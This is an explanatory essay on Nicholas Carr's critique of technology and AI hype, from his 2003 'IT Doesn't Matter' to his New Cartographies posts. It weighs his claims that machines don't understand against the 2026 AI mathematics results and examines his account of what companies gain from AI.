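# Nicholas Carr's criticism of AI hype and of claims that machines think

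## Who is Nicholas Carr, and how did he come to criticise AI?

Nicholas Carr (born 1959) is an American writer on technology, business and culture. A former executive editor of the *Harvard Business Review*, he made his name there in 2003 with an article in which he argued that companies spent too much on computers. His books since then include *Does IT Matter?* (2004); *The Big Switch* (2008), on cloud computing; *The Shallows* (2010), a Pulitzer Prize finalist about the internet and attention; *The Glass Cage* (2014), on automation; *Utopia Is Creepy* (2016), a collection of shorter pieces; and *Superbloom* (2025), on social media. He began a blog, Rough Type, in 2005 and moved to a newsletter, New Cartographies, in 2024. Jim Nielsen told his readers about the move in *We're All Content Creators for Machines*. The newsletter carries Dead Speech, Carr's series of posts on the cultural and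 economic consequences of AI.

Much of that series concerns large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Several of the companies that build these models say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Accelerationism is the view that they should build it as fast as possible because the benefits of AI outweigh its dangers. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently takes control from it. Carr was already commenting on this fear in 2014. His longest-running quarrel is with boosterism, which is promotion that overstates what a technology can do or how much good it will bring, often by people who profit from it. That quarrel began with servers and office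 software, long before the chatbots.

### *IT Doesn't Matter*

Carr's 2003 article grew out of the dot-com crash, the collapse in internet shares that began in 2000. He told Ann Bednarz (2013), of the trade publication Network World, that the hype of the boom years had set him thinking, and that he had meant to attack computer vendors' main sales message, that a firm had to buy the latest hardware and software or get left behind.

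In *IT Doesn’t Matter*, Carr (2003) argued that information technology (IT) became less important to strategy as it grew more powerful and more common, the opposite of what managers assumed at the time. A firm gains an edge only by having or doing something that its rivals can't, and by 2003 practically any firm could afford to store, process and send data.

The argument depends on a distinction between proprietary and infrastructural technologies. A proprietary technology, such as a patented drug, belongs in effect to one company and can keep that company's profits high while the protection lasts. An infrastructural technology is worth far more when everyone shares it. Carr asks the reader to imagine an early nineteenth-century manufacturer that owned all the rights to the railroad. It could build private lines between its suppliers and its factories and might profit from them, but an open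 network would benefit the whole economy so much more that it was bound to prevail.

Carr thought executives were misled by the early period, when an infrastructural technology is still scarce and behaves like a proprietary one. At the turn of the twentieth century, the largest American maker of nuts and bolts had its factory near Niagara Falls, close to one of the first big hydroelectric plants. Other manufacturers got ahead by understanding electricity sooner. They put motors on individual machines, while their competitors went on driving the old pulleys and gears from a single source. Investment then surges, as it did in railways, where the world's track grew from 17,424 kilometres in 1846 to 309,641 thirty years later. Companies build too much capacity, prices fall, standards settle, and suppliers start building the best practices into the product, so everyone can buy what one clever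 firm had worked out for itself.

Carr argued that computing would go the same way, only faster. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and the price of a unit of processing power fell from $480 in 1978 to $4 by 1995. His best example is American Hospital Supply, a distributor that in 1976 gave hospitals an electronic ordering system no competitor could offer. Between 1978 and 1983 its sales grew by 13% a year and its profits by 18%. Personal computers, packaged software and networking standards followed, and by the start of the 1990s the company's executives saw the system as a burden.

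He therefore gave companies deliberately dull advice, which was to spend less on IT, let impatient rivals pay for the experiments, and worry about outages and security breaches. He cited a consulting firm, Alinean, which had compared 7,500 large American companies and found that the 25 with the best returns spent 0.8% of their revenue on IT, against 3.7% at the typical company. Vendors gained from the overspending, he wrote, because they had become very good at parcelling out new features so that customers had to keep upgrading. He suggested that managers look at Microsoft's profit margin to see how much money there was to save.

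Technology vendors objected to *IT Doesn’t Matter*, and Carr's web page on it lists the replies through 2003 and into 2004. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft said "hogwash". Carly Fiorina of Hewlett-Packard said Carr was "dead wrong". Craig Barrett, the chief executive of Intel, protested that IT was critical to competitiveness. Carr had never denied this, because something can be essential to every firm and still set none of them apart. A software executive boasted in *Fortune* of selling several of the hundred largest American companies a system that would differentiate them. Carr asked how much it could differentiate them if several of them already had it.

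The magazine printed better objections in letters responding to Carr. John Seely Brown, formerly chief scientist at Xerox, and the consultant John Hagel agreed that companies had overspent. But they argued that the advantage came from the new ways of working that IT makes possible, which are much harder to buy than the machines. They cited a McKinsey study that found a clear link between IT investment and productivity in only six of 59 industries. In those six, they argued, some company had changed how it did business and forced the others to follow. F. Warren McFarlan and Richard Nolan of Harvard Business School attacked Carr's historical parallel. Trains became about six times faster over eighty years, they wrote, while a computer made in 2000 ran ten million times faster than one from the 1960s.

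The objection that has aged best is Steve Lohr's. Lohr, who covered technology for the *New York Times*, reviewed the book version in 2004 for the business magazine *strategy+business*. The review, *Does Nick Carr Matter?*, called the book "flawed — but right" in its subtitle. Lohr objected that, unlike a railway, which moves freight, a computer does whatever someone can write a program for, so the technology can keep turning into something else. Carr had treated the bursting of the investment bubble as the most definite sign that the buildout of IT was nearly over. Lohr pointed out that computing had already gone through two booms and busts, in the late 1960s and the mid-1980s, and that neither had ended its development. He was also unimpressed by the spending figures, which show only that a company's total spending on IT doesn't determine its profitability. He gave the example of Google,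 which ran on cheap hardware and free software but was still beating its rivals on technology.

### How the 2003 argument has held up

Carr's prediction that firms would buy computing over the internet much as they buy electricity has held up very well for infrastructure. Amazon began selling computing this way in 2006. A columnist who had harshly criticised Carr in print conceded in CIO's *Cloud Mea Culpa* that he had been right, "sort of". Analysts at RedMonk say that every customer of the big cloud providers is to some extent agreeing that the infrastructure isn't worth owning. But the comparison with electricity was too neat. *What we got wrong about the cloud* (2025), a blog post by a former industry analyst, points out that the providers sell many different services, that customers can't switch between providers as they can between electricity suppliers, and that the promised savings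 often don't appear.

Carr's forecast about industries was wrong. In May 2003, before Facebook, YouTube or the iPhone existed, he wrote that most of the transformations IT would bring about had probably already happened or were under way. He greatly understated how many new things IT departments would have to deal with, though he admitted to Bednarz only that he had probably understated it.

Carr's central thesis is also in doubt because the largest firms did not settle for off-the-shelf software. Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, found that proprietary IT accounts for most of the growth in industry concentration, and that the top four firms in each industry benefit disproportionately. Firms invest about $250 billion a year in proprietary software. This would be hard to explain if rivals could quickly copy any advantage that came from IT. In *IT investments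 that matter*, a study of publicly traded American companies, McAfee and Brynjolfsson found that IT had helped push competition to unprecedented levels since the mid-1990s and made rivals harder to outpace. That fits Carr's claim that leads don't last, but it fits less well with his advice to hold back on IT.

Others have since made the same argument about AI instead of IT. In *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, the strategy professor Jay Barney and the computer scientist David Wingate argue that AI will lift whole markets and therefore favour no single company. Barney told Carrier Management (2025) that every firm will have to respond to AI, and that human ingenuity and drive will set firms apart. Bessen's finding is a problem for this argument too, if the biggest firms build AI systems that others can't buy.

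In 2003, Carr took the power of computers for granted and asked who would keep the profit from them. His suspicion of the sales pitch helped him answer that question well, but he wrongly assumed that the technology was close to its final form. He could make the same mistake in judging AI, which has changed even faster.

### What Carr said about AI in 2008

The article led to a book contract for Carr and soon to a living as a freelance writer. In about 2008 he turned from corporate computing to how computers affect culture and people. In the summer of 2008 *The Atlantic* ran his essay "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" on its cover. Readers remember his complaint that after a decade online he could no longer lose himself in a long book, and his suspicion that the web was retraining his brain.

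*Is Google Making Us Stupid?* (Carr, 2008) is also about AI, though this part is less well known. It quotes Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, on the subject. Page said in a speech that the ultimate search engine would be as smart as people, or smarter, and that working on search was, for Google, a way to work on AI. Brin told *Newsweek* in 2004 that people would be better off with all the world's information attached directly to their brains, or with an artificial brain smarter than their own. In 2007 Page told a gathering of scientists that Google was trying to build AI on a large scale.

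Carr called their ambition natural, even admirable, for two mathematically gifted people with a great deal of cash, and he did not predict that they would fail. But the phrase "better off" unsettled him, because he took it to imply that intelligence is the output of a mechanical process, a series of steps that someone can isolate, measure and optimise. On that view, a human brain is "just an outdated computer" with too little processing speed and storage.

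He traces the attitude to Frederick Winslow Taylor, who took a stopwatch into the Midvale Steel plant in Philadelphia in the late nineteenth century, broke each machinist's job into small steps, and worked out precise instructions for each one. Productivity rose sharply, and the men complained that he had turned them into automatons. In Carr's account, Google was applying Taylor's approach to mental work. It ran thousands of experiments a day to help people find information and get the gist faster, and it left little room for contemplation, the slow, undirected part of reading in which people make their own connections.

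Carr conflates the belief that a machine might one day match human intelligence with the belief that a person is a slow machine in need of an upgrade. Someone can hold the first belief without the second. His objection applies to Brin's remark, which was about improving people, but much less to Page's, which was about building a better search engine.

Carr also examined the financial incentives, as he had in 2003. He argued that the faster people move around the web, the more links they click, the more a company like Google learns about them and the more advertisements it can show. Such companies therefore don't want to encourage leisurely reading: "It's in their economic interest to drive us to distraction." The essay ends with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which pleads to keep its mind while the astronauts around it behave like robots. Carr feared that if people let computers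 mediate their understanding of the world, their own intelligence would flatten into artificial intelligence.

Carr hedged his argument more than the title suggests. He wrote that anecdotes don't prove much and that the long-term experiments had yet to be done. He also acknowledged that Socrates had similar worries about writing and failed to foresee what it would do for knowledge. His only systematic evidence on reading habits was a University College London study of computer logs from two research sites, which found that visitors typically read a page or two and then moved on to another site. The study is good evidence of how people use research sites, but it can't show whether those people had lost the ability to read a novel.

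John Battelle (2008) replied to Carr with considerable exasperation on 10 June in *Google*, a post on his blog about the search business. He thought Carr and his friends were sad that people no longer read long narratives and were blaming the internet, much as others had once blamed television. Carr felt that his mind was changing for the worse, but Battelle felt his own brain "light up" when he spent hours following a subject across the web, skimming hundreds of links and reading some of them deeply. He answered the charge that Google profits from distraction by noting that the company encouraged its employees to spend 20% of their time on projects they were passionate about.

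Carr's and Battelle's anecdotes about their own brains don't settle anything. How Google treats its engineers has no bearing on Carr's argument, which was about what Google earns from the people who use it. In the comments under Battelle's post, a reader who signed as JG made Carr's case better than Carr had. JG wrote that designers could build a search engine that helps people dig into their results and compare them, but those people would then type fewer new queries and see fewer advertisements. Battelle said almost nothing about AI. He quoted the line about intelligence flattening and exclaimed at it, but never addressed whether a mind is the sort of thing an engineer can optimise.

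In *The Glass Cage* (2014), Carr turned from writing about reading to writing about work, and argued that automation can erode the skills of people who rely on it. He published an essay titled "Automation Makes Us Dumb" in the *Wall Street Journal* the same year. In 2024 he opened New Cartographies with "Dead Labor, Dead Speech", an essay about language models and the human writing they use.

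## Why does Carr doubt that machines understand?

Carr thinks AI systems do one thing that minds do, generalising from examples, and that people who call this intelligence leave out the rest of the mind. He made this argument in "Against Compression", a 2025 post in New Cartographies. Nielsen (2025) reproduces several of the post's main passages in a note also titled *Against Compression*.

### The argument of "Against Compression"

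Carr rereads the letters AGI as "artificial generalizing intelligence". Put in order, his argument goes like this:

1. AI systems can see common patterns in different things and derive general categories or rules from them.
2. Human intelligence includes this ability, but it also includes abilities that free people from rules and patterns, such as imaginative, metaphorical and critical thinking, contemplation, and aesthetic perception.
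3. AI systems lack those other abilities.
4. So the people who call these systems intelligent have cut the word down to fit what their machines can do.

It is easy to accept that AI generalises and that people do more than generalise. Carr's argument depends on the further claim that machines can't do the rest, which he supports partly with history. He writes that computer scientists solved the problem of automated abstracting by throwing data and computing power at it, without any elegant theory of cognition or language. That fairly describes how large language models came about, but it doesn't tell us much about what they can do, since a crude method can produce a sophisticated result. Human cognition, for example, came from natural selection, which involved no theory of cognition.

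Metaphor is an awkward item on Carr's list, because making a metaphor means seeing a common pattern in two different things, which is almost exactly how he describes generalising. His own phrase for machine-written text, "dead speech", is an example. He explained on Rough Type that he took Marx's idea that capital is dead labour and applied it to the output of language models. Carr could say that the skill lies in judging which resemblances are worth pointing out, and that machines lack this judgement, but he would have to argue for that rather than just assume that metaphor is separate from pattern-finding.

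The charge that companies have narrowed the meaning of "intelligence" also doesn't fit well with how they talk about AGI. Several of them still describe AGI as a goal, and matching people across most mental tasks is a broad standard.

Carr ends by arguing that, because people have made computer systems the main channel for thought and culture, the flaws in those systems gradually become part of society's norms. Mark Zuckerberg, whom Carr calls brilliant but socially maladroit, came to set the terms on which people socialise. Carr thinks the designers of AI, "brilliant but intellectually crippled", are now likely to do the same for how people think. This worry about power doesn't really depend on the earlier argument, since a company whose model understood everything perfectly would have even more influence over its users' thinking. The argument adds a guess that this influence would lead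 people to prize generalising and neglect other parts of thinking. Studying a model's inner workings can't confirm or refute that guess, because it is a prediction about people.

### Patterns, meaning and the brain

Carr makes narrower versions of the argument in other posts that Nielsen excerpted. In "Creative Work in an Age of Digital Production" he writes that evaluating a work of art takes a mind, while finding a pattern takes "only a statistical procedure". His example is MrBeast, a popular YouTube creator. In Carr's account, machines, not MrBeast, worked out what makes a video spread, and he uses their numbers to decide what to make.

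Carr is writing there about "the machines of media automation", the software that decides which videos people see, and his description suits it well. A program doesn't need to understand a video's jokes to predict that millions of people will watch it. His description is harder to apply to a language model, because the model's answer depends on the content of the question.

In "The Mechanization of Meaning", Carr divides the work of media into creating, selecting and transmitting messages. Machines took over transmission with the telegraph and the telephone. They began to take over selection with Facebook's News Feed, in about 2006, and Carr objects that computers with "no sense of meaning themselves" were now making decisions about meaning. With ChatGPT, machines began to write messages too.

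He had already sketched this sequence in 2024 on Rough Type, in a post about an Apple feature that rewrites people's messages in different styles. Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* had tried the "Professional" style on a note to her mother, and "I'll be home tomorrow" became "I anticipate returning home tomorrow." The new version kept the information but no longer sounded like a note to a mother. Engineers can fix a fault like that, but Carr would hardly conclude that the software then understood Stern's message.

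"Botched Little Animals" deals with the opposite mistake of describing people as machines. Carr lists what people have taken the brain for over the ages: a hydraulic pumping system, a clock, a telephone switching network, a digital computer and now a large language model. He had objected to the computer version in 2008, when writing about Google. The list is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that a language model must understand because the brain is also just predicting the next word. It is an equally good reason to distrust confident claims that the brain does something no machine could, since those also need a theory of the brain. And a fashionable comparison can still be correct, as it is when we call the heart a pump.

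### What Carr said before the chatbots

Carr's doubts predate ChatGPT. He ended *The Shallows* in 2010 with Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who wrote one of the first chatbots in the 1960s and was later alarmed by what people expected of computers. inkdroid's *The Shallows* (2024), a blogger's notes on the book, quotes the passage. Weizenbaum had come to believe that people are most human in what is "least computable" about them, such as the connections between mind and body and the capacity for emotion and empathy. This definition is difficult to rely on because engineers keep extending what computers can do.

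In 2017 Carr reviewed *Deep Thinking*, Garry Kasparov's book about chess and AI, for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. An extract in Rough Type's *The master and the machine* retells Kasparov's 1997 match against IBM's computer Deep Blue. Kasparov won the first game, but in the second he resigned a position that he could have drawn, and he never recovered his nerve. He was used to reading his opponents' minds, but with Deep Blue, Carr writes, "there was no mind to read". Carr thinks this was one of the computer's greatest advantages, because it created doubt in Kasparov. In Carr's account, then, a machine without a mind beat the world champion at a game people had long treated as a test of intellect.

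Carr's 2020 Rough Type post *What is it like to be a smartphone?* starts from a 1974 article in which the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that bats have experiences even though people can't know what they are like. Carr points out that people recognise other animals as conscious because they share an evolutionary history and a similar body with them, but not with computers. If a computer ever became conscious, its consciousness would be so unlike ours that "we probably wouldn't even recognize it". Studying its code wouldn't help, just as reading someone's DNA doesn't reveal what it's like to be that person. The Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a human's, wouldn't help either, because it only measures how well a machine can imitate us. Carr allows that phones may already have rich experiences.

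This is hard to reconcile with Carr's later statement that the machines of media automation lack a mind, because people can't rule out a machine's mind if they couldn't recognise one. Perhaps Carr uses "mind" in the later post to mean something more practical, such as the ability to judge a painting, but that would be a different claim.

### Three claims that Carr runs together

Carr tends to treat three claims as one. He says or implies that machines have no experience, meaning that it doesn't feel like anything to be one. He also says that they produce the right words without understanding what the words mean, and that there are things they can't do.

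A machine's performance can't settle whether it has experience, for the reasons Carr gave in 2020. Whether performance can settle if a machine understands depends on what "understanding" means. The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument that it can't. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese but sits in a room with a rulebook and answers Chinese questions so well that people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle concluded that giving correct answers isn't enough for understanding. Others think understanding is nothing more than a set of abilities, such as explaining an idea, using it in a new setting and noticing when someone has got it wrong. On that view, a machine with all these abilities would understand.

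Only the claim that machines can't do certain things can be tested straightforwardly. Carr's list in "Against Compression" mixes abilities with experiences. Critical thinking looks like an ability, because we can check whether a program finds the flaw in an argument. Contemplation and aesthetic perception sound much more like experiences. Imagination could be either, which is probably why people on both sides of this dispute appeal to it.

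### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

Mathematics is a hard test of what machines can do, because nobody knows the answer to an open problem beforehand, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable language. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to the company, a single AI agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt, so people gave it little guidance.

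According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and made progress on 372, fewer than one in ten. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Only 78 of the results, or 21%, are counterexamples. A machine can sometimes find a counterexample by trying a great many cases, but a general proof has to cover infinitely many cases at once, so the model wasn't only solving problems that suit brute search.

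On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. The proof was 17 million lines long. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thought this was probably more Lean than people had ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

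In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post of 2 December 2026, djbinder wrote that AI systems had become superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. Within a few months, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of these problems. In mid-2025, the big news had been that AI could match the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

This gives Carr's critics a strong reply. A program that only repeated the most common patterns in the mathematical literature would repeat the approaches that had already failed. Sounding plausible wouldn't help either, because Lean rejects any argument with a gap in it. So either the models do more than match patterns, or pattern matching can achieve far more than Carr suggests when he contrasts it with imagination, and both possibilities are a problem for his argument.

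Roman Sauer's reaction shows how hard it is to separate understanding from mere generalising. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses to the October release, Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which is to replace a manifold, a kind of smooth geometric space, with an object from ergodic theory, a different part of mathematics. OpenAI's model had used the trick, and two papers built on it, to solve two problems that Sauer thought could hardly be further apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative", though a sceptic can say that the model found a pattern in human work and reused it. But if reusing a trick where nobody expected it is mere generalising, then so is much of human mathematics. Sauer repeated an old piece of wisdom among mathematicians that each of them has only a few tricks and keeps applying them.

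Carr's best answer would be to accept the proofs but argue that they were never the main purpose of mathematics. Many mathematicians said this before the biggest results arrived. In June, Harris (2026) wrote in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the field's main goal is to expand human understanding, and that the industry's publicity was distorting this. In August, Collas (2026) wrote in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that theorems and proofs are the "residue" of the work, whose real product is human understanding. In September, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, published "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding and that companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks.

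Like Carr in "Against Compression", the medallists object that companies take the part of a human activity that their machines can do and treat it as the whole. Carr has made a similar point about education, arguing that a student's essay is a proxy for the learning that went into it and that a chatbot can supply the essay without the learning.

The Riemann proof seems to fit this argument well, because for a few days mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true but had no readable account of why. The proof came to more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, and the headline of TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) called it unreadable to humans. But on 25 November a version of 76,000 lines appeared, less than a hundredth of the length, and the mathematician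 Michael Rubinstein confirmed by computer that it was also correct. People may well come to understand the proof.

However, the mathematicians are talking about whether people understand, while Carr's claim is about whether machines do. The medallists' objection would stand even if Claude had grasped every step of its proof, so it can't show that Claude grasped none of them. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) comes closer to the issue in *The Mathocalypse*. He credits the OpenAI papers with "clever new ideas" and wants to keep human understanding at the centre of the enterprise. But he makes an exception for anyone who is happy to leave the understanding to AI models as well, so he evidently doesn't think it impossible for them to understand.

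This defence also carries a risk for Carr. He accuses the companies of shrinking "intelligence" to whatever their machines can do. If he stops counting chess, and then proofs, as signs of understanding once machines can do them, his critics can accuse him of shrinking "understanding" to whatever machines can't yet do. To avoid that, he would have to name in advance something a machine could do that would change his mind.

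Carr's argument is stronger when it comes to art. Lean can check a proof without having a mind, so a model can try one idea after another and find out which ones work. No program can judge a novel that way. The results of 2026 didn't test Carr's claim that evaluating art takes a mind, so they do little to weaken it.

### The machine as maker

In 2026 Carr wrote a Dead Speech post that seems somewhat at odds with these doubts. It combines ideas from the philosophers Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders. Arendt wrote about *homo faber*, man the maker, the artisan or artist who creates durable works that give people a world to live in. Anders wrote about "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel in front of their machines at having been born rather than manufactured. Carr argues that generative AI is a *machina faber*, a machine that makes. "The tool becomes a maker itself," he writes, "whatever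 its current and future shortcomings".

Carr suggests that people are turning into *homo fictor*, after a Latin word for a maker that also hints at fakery. In his view, people who use AI to write or compose will always feel like frauds, and those who refuse to use it will be suspected of using it anyway. He cites the novelist Andrea Bartz. After a publisher cancelled the novel *Shy Girl* because its prose seemed to show signs of AI use, Bartz wrote that she was bracing for readers to ask whether she had really written her own thrillers.

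If machines can only find patterns and have no imagination, it's not obvious why a novelist should feel shame in front of them. The suspicion that Bartz fears makes sense only if a machine can write a thriller good enough to pass for hers. Carr needn't be contradicting himself, because a machine could write such a thriller without understanding it. Anders, writing in the 1950s about factory goods and early computers, didn't think they had minds. In his account, people are shamed by what machines can do. So Carr's post is compatible with the view that machines don't experience or understand anything, but it is much harder to reconcile with the view that they can't do creative work. Carr seems to have given up much of that second claim without saying so.

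Carr's account of the shame also has a weakness. When Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, he admitted to "a loss of a principal guiding light", but he also said that he was amazed by what he had seen and saw it as a dawn across science. He works for Anthropic and has reason to be cheerful about Claude. Still, he describes grief and wonder, not shame. Carr says that people who use AI are ashamed "even if you're in denial". If denying shame counts as a sign of it, nothing Alpöge or anyone else says about their feelings could count against Carr's claim.

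## What does Carr think companies gain from their claims about AI?

In four New Cartographies posts, Carr describes four ways companies profit from AI. They put off awkward questions about what it costs, get their raw material from other people's writing, replace paid artists with cheaper content, and make people depend on them. Only the first depends directly on what companies say about AI. They could make money in the other three ways without boasting, so his account explains why companies build and sell these systems better than it explains the hype.

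### Promises of abundance

In "All What Is Delicious to Man", Carr argues that people waste things when they expect abundance and use them carefully when they expect scarcity. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, he parodies the industry's reassurances. In the parody, nobody should worry about the energy that data centres consume, because data centres will make energy free, or about the money that technology companies are amassing, because the companies will make everyone prosperous. Nor should anyone worry about the hours people spend looking at screens, because "through those screens lies paradise".

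A company that convinces people AI will bring benefits later no longer has to justify the resources it uses now. Those resources can already be measured, but the benefits have no date, so nobody can show that the company has failed to deliver them. Every long-term investment, including the railways, asks people to accept costs now for benefits later, so the important question is who loses if the benefits never come. Carr's complaint is strongest when the losses fall on people who never agreed to the risk, such as neighbours whose electricity bills rise because of a data centre, rather than on the investors who chose to take it.

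The industry also gains prestige. Carr (2026), writing in the online magazine UnHerd, quotes a 2023 manifesto in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called technology "liberatory of the human soul". Carr says one can enjoy the benefits of innovation and still find this "triumphalist blather" repugnant. In his view, such talk gives technology the place that art, literature and even religion used to hold, and makes Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk "our new T. S. Eliots". He supports this with figures on the decline of reading, including a 40% fall over twenty years in the number of Americans who read for pleasure. Most of those twenty years came before ChatGPT, so the figure is weak evidence about generative AI.

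### Dead labour and dead speech

"Dead Labor, Dead Speech" (2024) is about where language models get their material. Marx called capital dead labour because a machine such as a loom contains the past work of the people who built it. He compared capital to a vampire because it lives off the living workers who operate it. In the post's opening, which appears on Rough Type, Carr replaces the workers' labour with writing, art, photography and music. People produce "living speech", which becomes the raw material for "dead speech" in the same forms. He writes that without people's words, pictures and songs, the models would be "as silent as a corpse in a casket".

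AI companies benefit commercially because other people have already made their raw material, usually for some other purpose. Social media companies had turned people's posts into content for other people to read. Language models use those posts as what Carr, quoted by Nielsen, calls "content for machine consumption". Nielsen adds that a model obscures whose words it draws on, which he calls "knowledge laundering". The industry's claims help it here, because people who think of a model as a mind with its own ideas are less likely to ask whose writing it learned from.

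Carr had noticed the value of old text before he drew the analogy. In a 2023 Rough Type post, he called two recent deals "asset plays". Musk had bought Twitter, which gave him "a big pile of content" for the language model he was building at his company xAI. The private-equity firm KKR was buying the publisher Simon & Schuster, and Carr hinted that it too was interested in more than literature, though he offered no evidence about what KKR planned.

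Carr's analogy with Marx fits badly in several places. For Marx, the dead labour is in the loom, which goes on to make cloth. Carr applies "dead speech" to the text a model produces, which corresponds to the cloth. Richard Kirk, of the University of California, Los Angeles, stays closer to Marx when he identifies dead labour with the servers, datasets and architectures behind AI. Carr's version works better when a company trains a new model on an older model's output, because the dead speech then becomes part of the machinery.

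Text also differs from labour in that copying doesn't use it up. A novel still exists after a company trains a model on it, whereas a weaver can't get back an hour spent at the loom. The novelist may still lose out if the company pays nothing or the model's stories compete with the novel. That is a serious grievance, but Marx was describing an employer who pays a wage and keeps the extra value the worker produces. And a vampire needs fresh blood, whereas a trained model would go on answering questions if everyone stopped writing, although its knowledge would go out of date.

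Marx's theory can also lead to a less gloomy conclusion than Carr's. In *Large Language Models, and the Humanization of Nature through Artificial Communication*, Nieto also starts from Marx but sees language models as realising people's capacity to communicate. Nieto blames capitalism for the alienation that results, whereas Carr's image of the corpse makes it sound as if the trouble is in the text itself.

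### The cheapest content people will accept

In "Dead, Loud and Snotty", Carr points out that most discussion of social media feeds is about demand, meaning how software matches each item to each person. He is more interested in supply. A platform delivers billions of items around the clock and profits from many tiny transactions, so it has to find "the cheapest possible content".

Carr's example is Spotify. Someone who puts on a playlist with a title like Lazy Sunday Morning wants a mood rather than a particular musician. Songs manufactured to sound like a familiar genre "stream by unnoticed", so the service can rely less on actual artists. Carr calls this a large-scale experiment to test "the fungibility of culture", or how far a company can swap one piece of music for another before listeners mind. Generative AI makes the experiment much bigger because a platform can produce songs for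 each listener on the spot, at even lower cost.

This is a convincing account of what a streaming service would like to do, but how far the service can go depends on its listeners. Someone washing the dishes may not care who made the music, but someone waiting for a particular singer's new album will. Carr recognises this when he says that the experiment is really testing human taste.

The Spotify example doesn't explain why companies hype AI, though. A service that slips generated songs into a playlist has no reason to boast about the AI that made them, and would probably prefer that listeners never thought about it. If Carr is right about the economics, we should expect some companies to say too little about AI.

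### Dependence

In his 2025 post "The Erasive Age", Carr makes a more general argument about media. He first concedes that people want to hear from others far away, and that without this they would lose "pretty much the entirety of modernity" (quoted in Nielsen 2025, *The Erasive Age*). But he argues that "erasure is good for business", because the more media has replaced direct experience, the more society has depended on media companies and the more those companies have earned. Carr thinks AI takes this further, because people now use it to structure their thoughts and words as well as to see the world.

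He gave a more concrete version in a 2026 interview with John Patrick Pullen, *The algorithm isn't going to serve you this Nicholas Carr interview*. People who rely on AI summaries start to think the originals aren't worth their time, then lose the ability to engage with them, and so need the summaries more. Eventually there is less reason to produce originals. This seems hard to reconcile with "Dead Labor, Dead Speech", because if AI companies feed on living speech, it is bad for them when writers give up. Each company might still offer summaries, since it gets all the profit from its own product and bears only part of the damage to the common supply of writing.

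Dependence doesn't guarantee a profit. Everyone depends on bread, but bakers don't get rich from it, because customers can go to another baker. Carr's argument works only if people depend on a particular company, or a few companies that don't compete very hard. Social networks meet this condition well, because people can't easily leave a network that all their friends use. Several companies sell similar chatbots, so chatbots meet it less well so far.

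Carr also told Pullen that AI companies profit from distracting people, a claim he had made about Google in 2008. This is true of any chatbot that carries advertising, but a company that charges an engineering firm for a model's work on a long programming task earns nothing by distracting the engineers.

Carr thinks the industry wants political power as well as money. In the same interview, he said that technology leaders used to consider politics beneath them, until politicians of both parties began to talk about regulation. They then saw a chance to influence Donald Trump's second administration and, in his words, "realized that they like power and so they went for it."

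### What a motive proves

If a company would say that its model saves scientists time whether or not this was true, hearing it say so shouldn't change what we believe. A motive can therefore make the company's word worthless as evidence, but it can't make the claim less likely. Anthropic had every reason to publicise the Riemann proof, and the proof is still correct. Similarly, Carr, who jokingly called himself "a prophet of doom" to Pullen, isn't wrong just because he has sold books by criticising technology for two decades.

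Carr thinks greed is only part of the explanation. When Meta handed fact-checking over to its users, he remarked that "the community doesn't send invoices", but he also blamed the sincere but mistaken belief that human relations improve as they become more efficient. In "Strong Men and Strong Machines" he quotes a story by the mathematician Norbert Wiener about an engineer who bought an expensive player-piano because he loved the mechanism and had no particular interest in the music. Some people who exaggerate what AI can do are probably also drawn more to the technology than to what it produces.

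A September 2026 survey shows how hard it can be to judge a seller's evidence. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, report that scientists save nearly seven hours a week by using AI and put most of that time back into research. Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech produced the study, and all three lead authors have posts at Google or DeepMind. But the 637 scientists who reported the savings had no obvious reason to flatter Google.

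The study also contains findings that deserve more trust than the headline figure, because Google gains nothing from them. Scientists reported a shift towards safer questions and a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu told Peter Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of that time checking the AI's output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking has just over five left.

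The way the researchers collected their data is a bigger weakness than the connection to Google. They recruited the scientists through online panels, which, as Hall points out, may have attracted too many frequent users of AI. The scientists also estimated their own time savings, which even an honest person can easily get wrong because it is hard to know how long a task would have taken without the tool.

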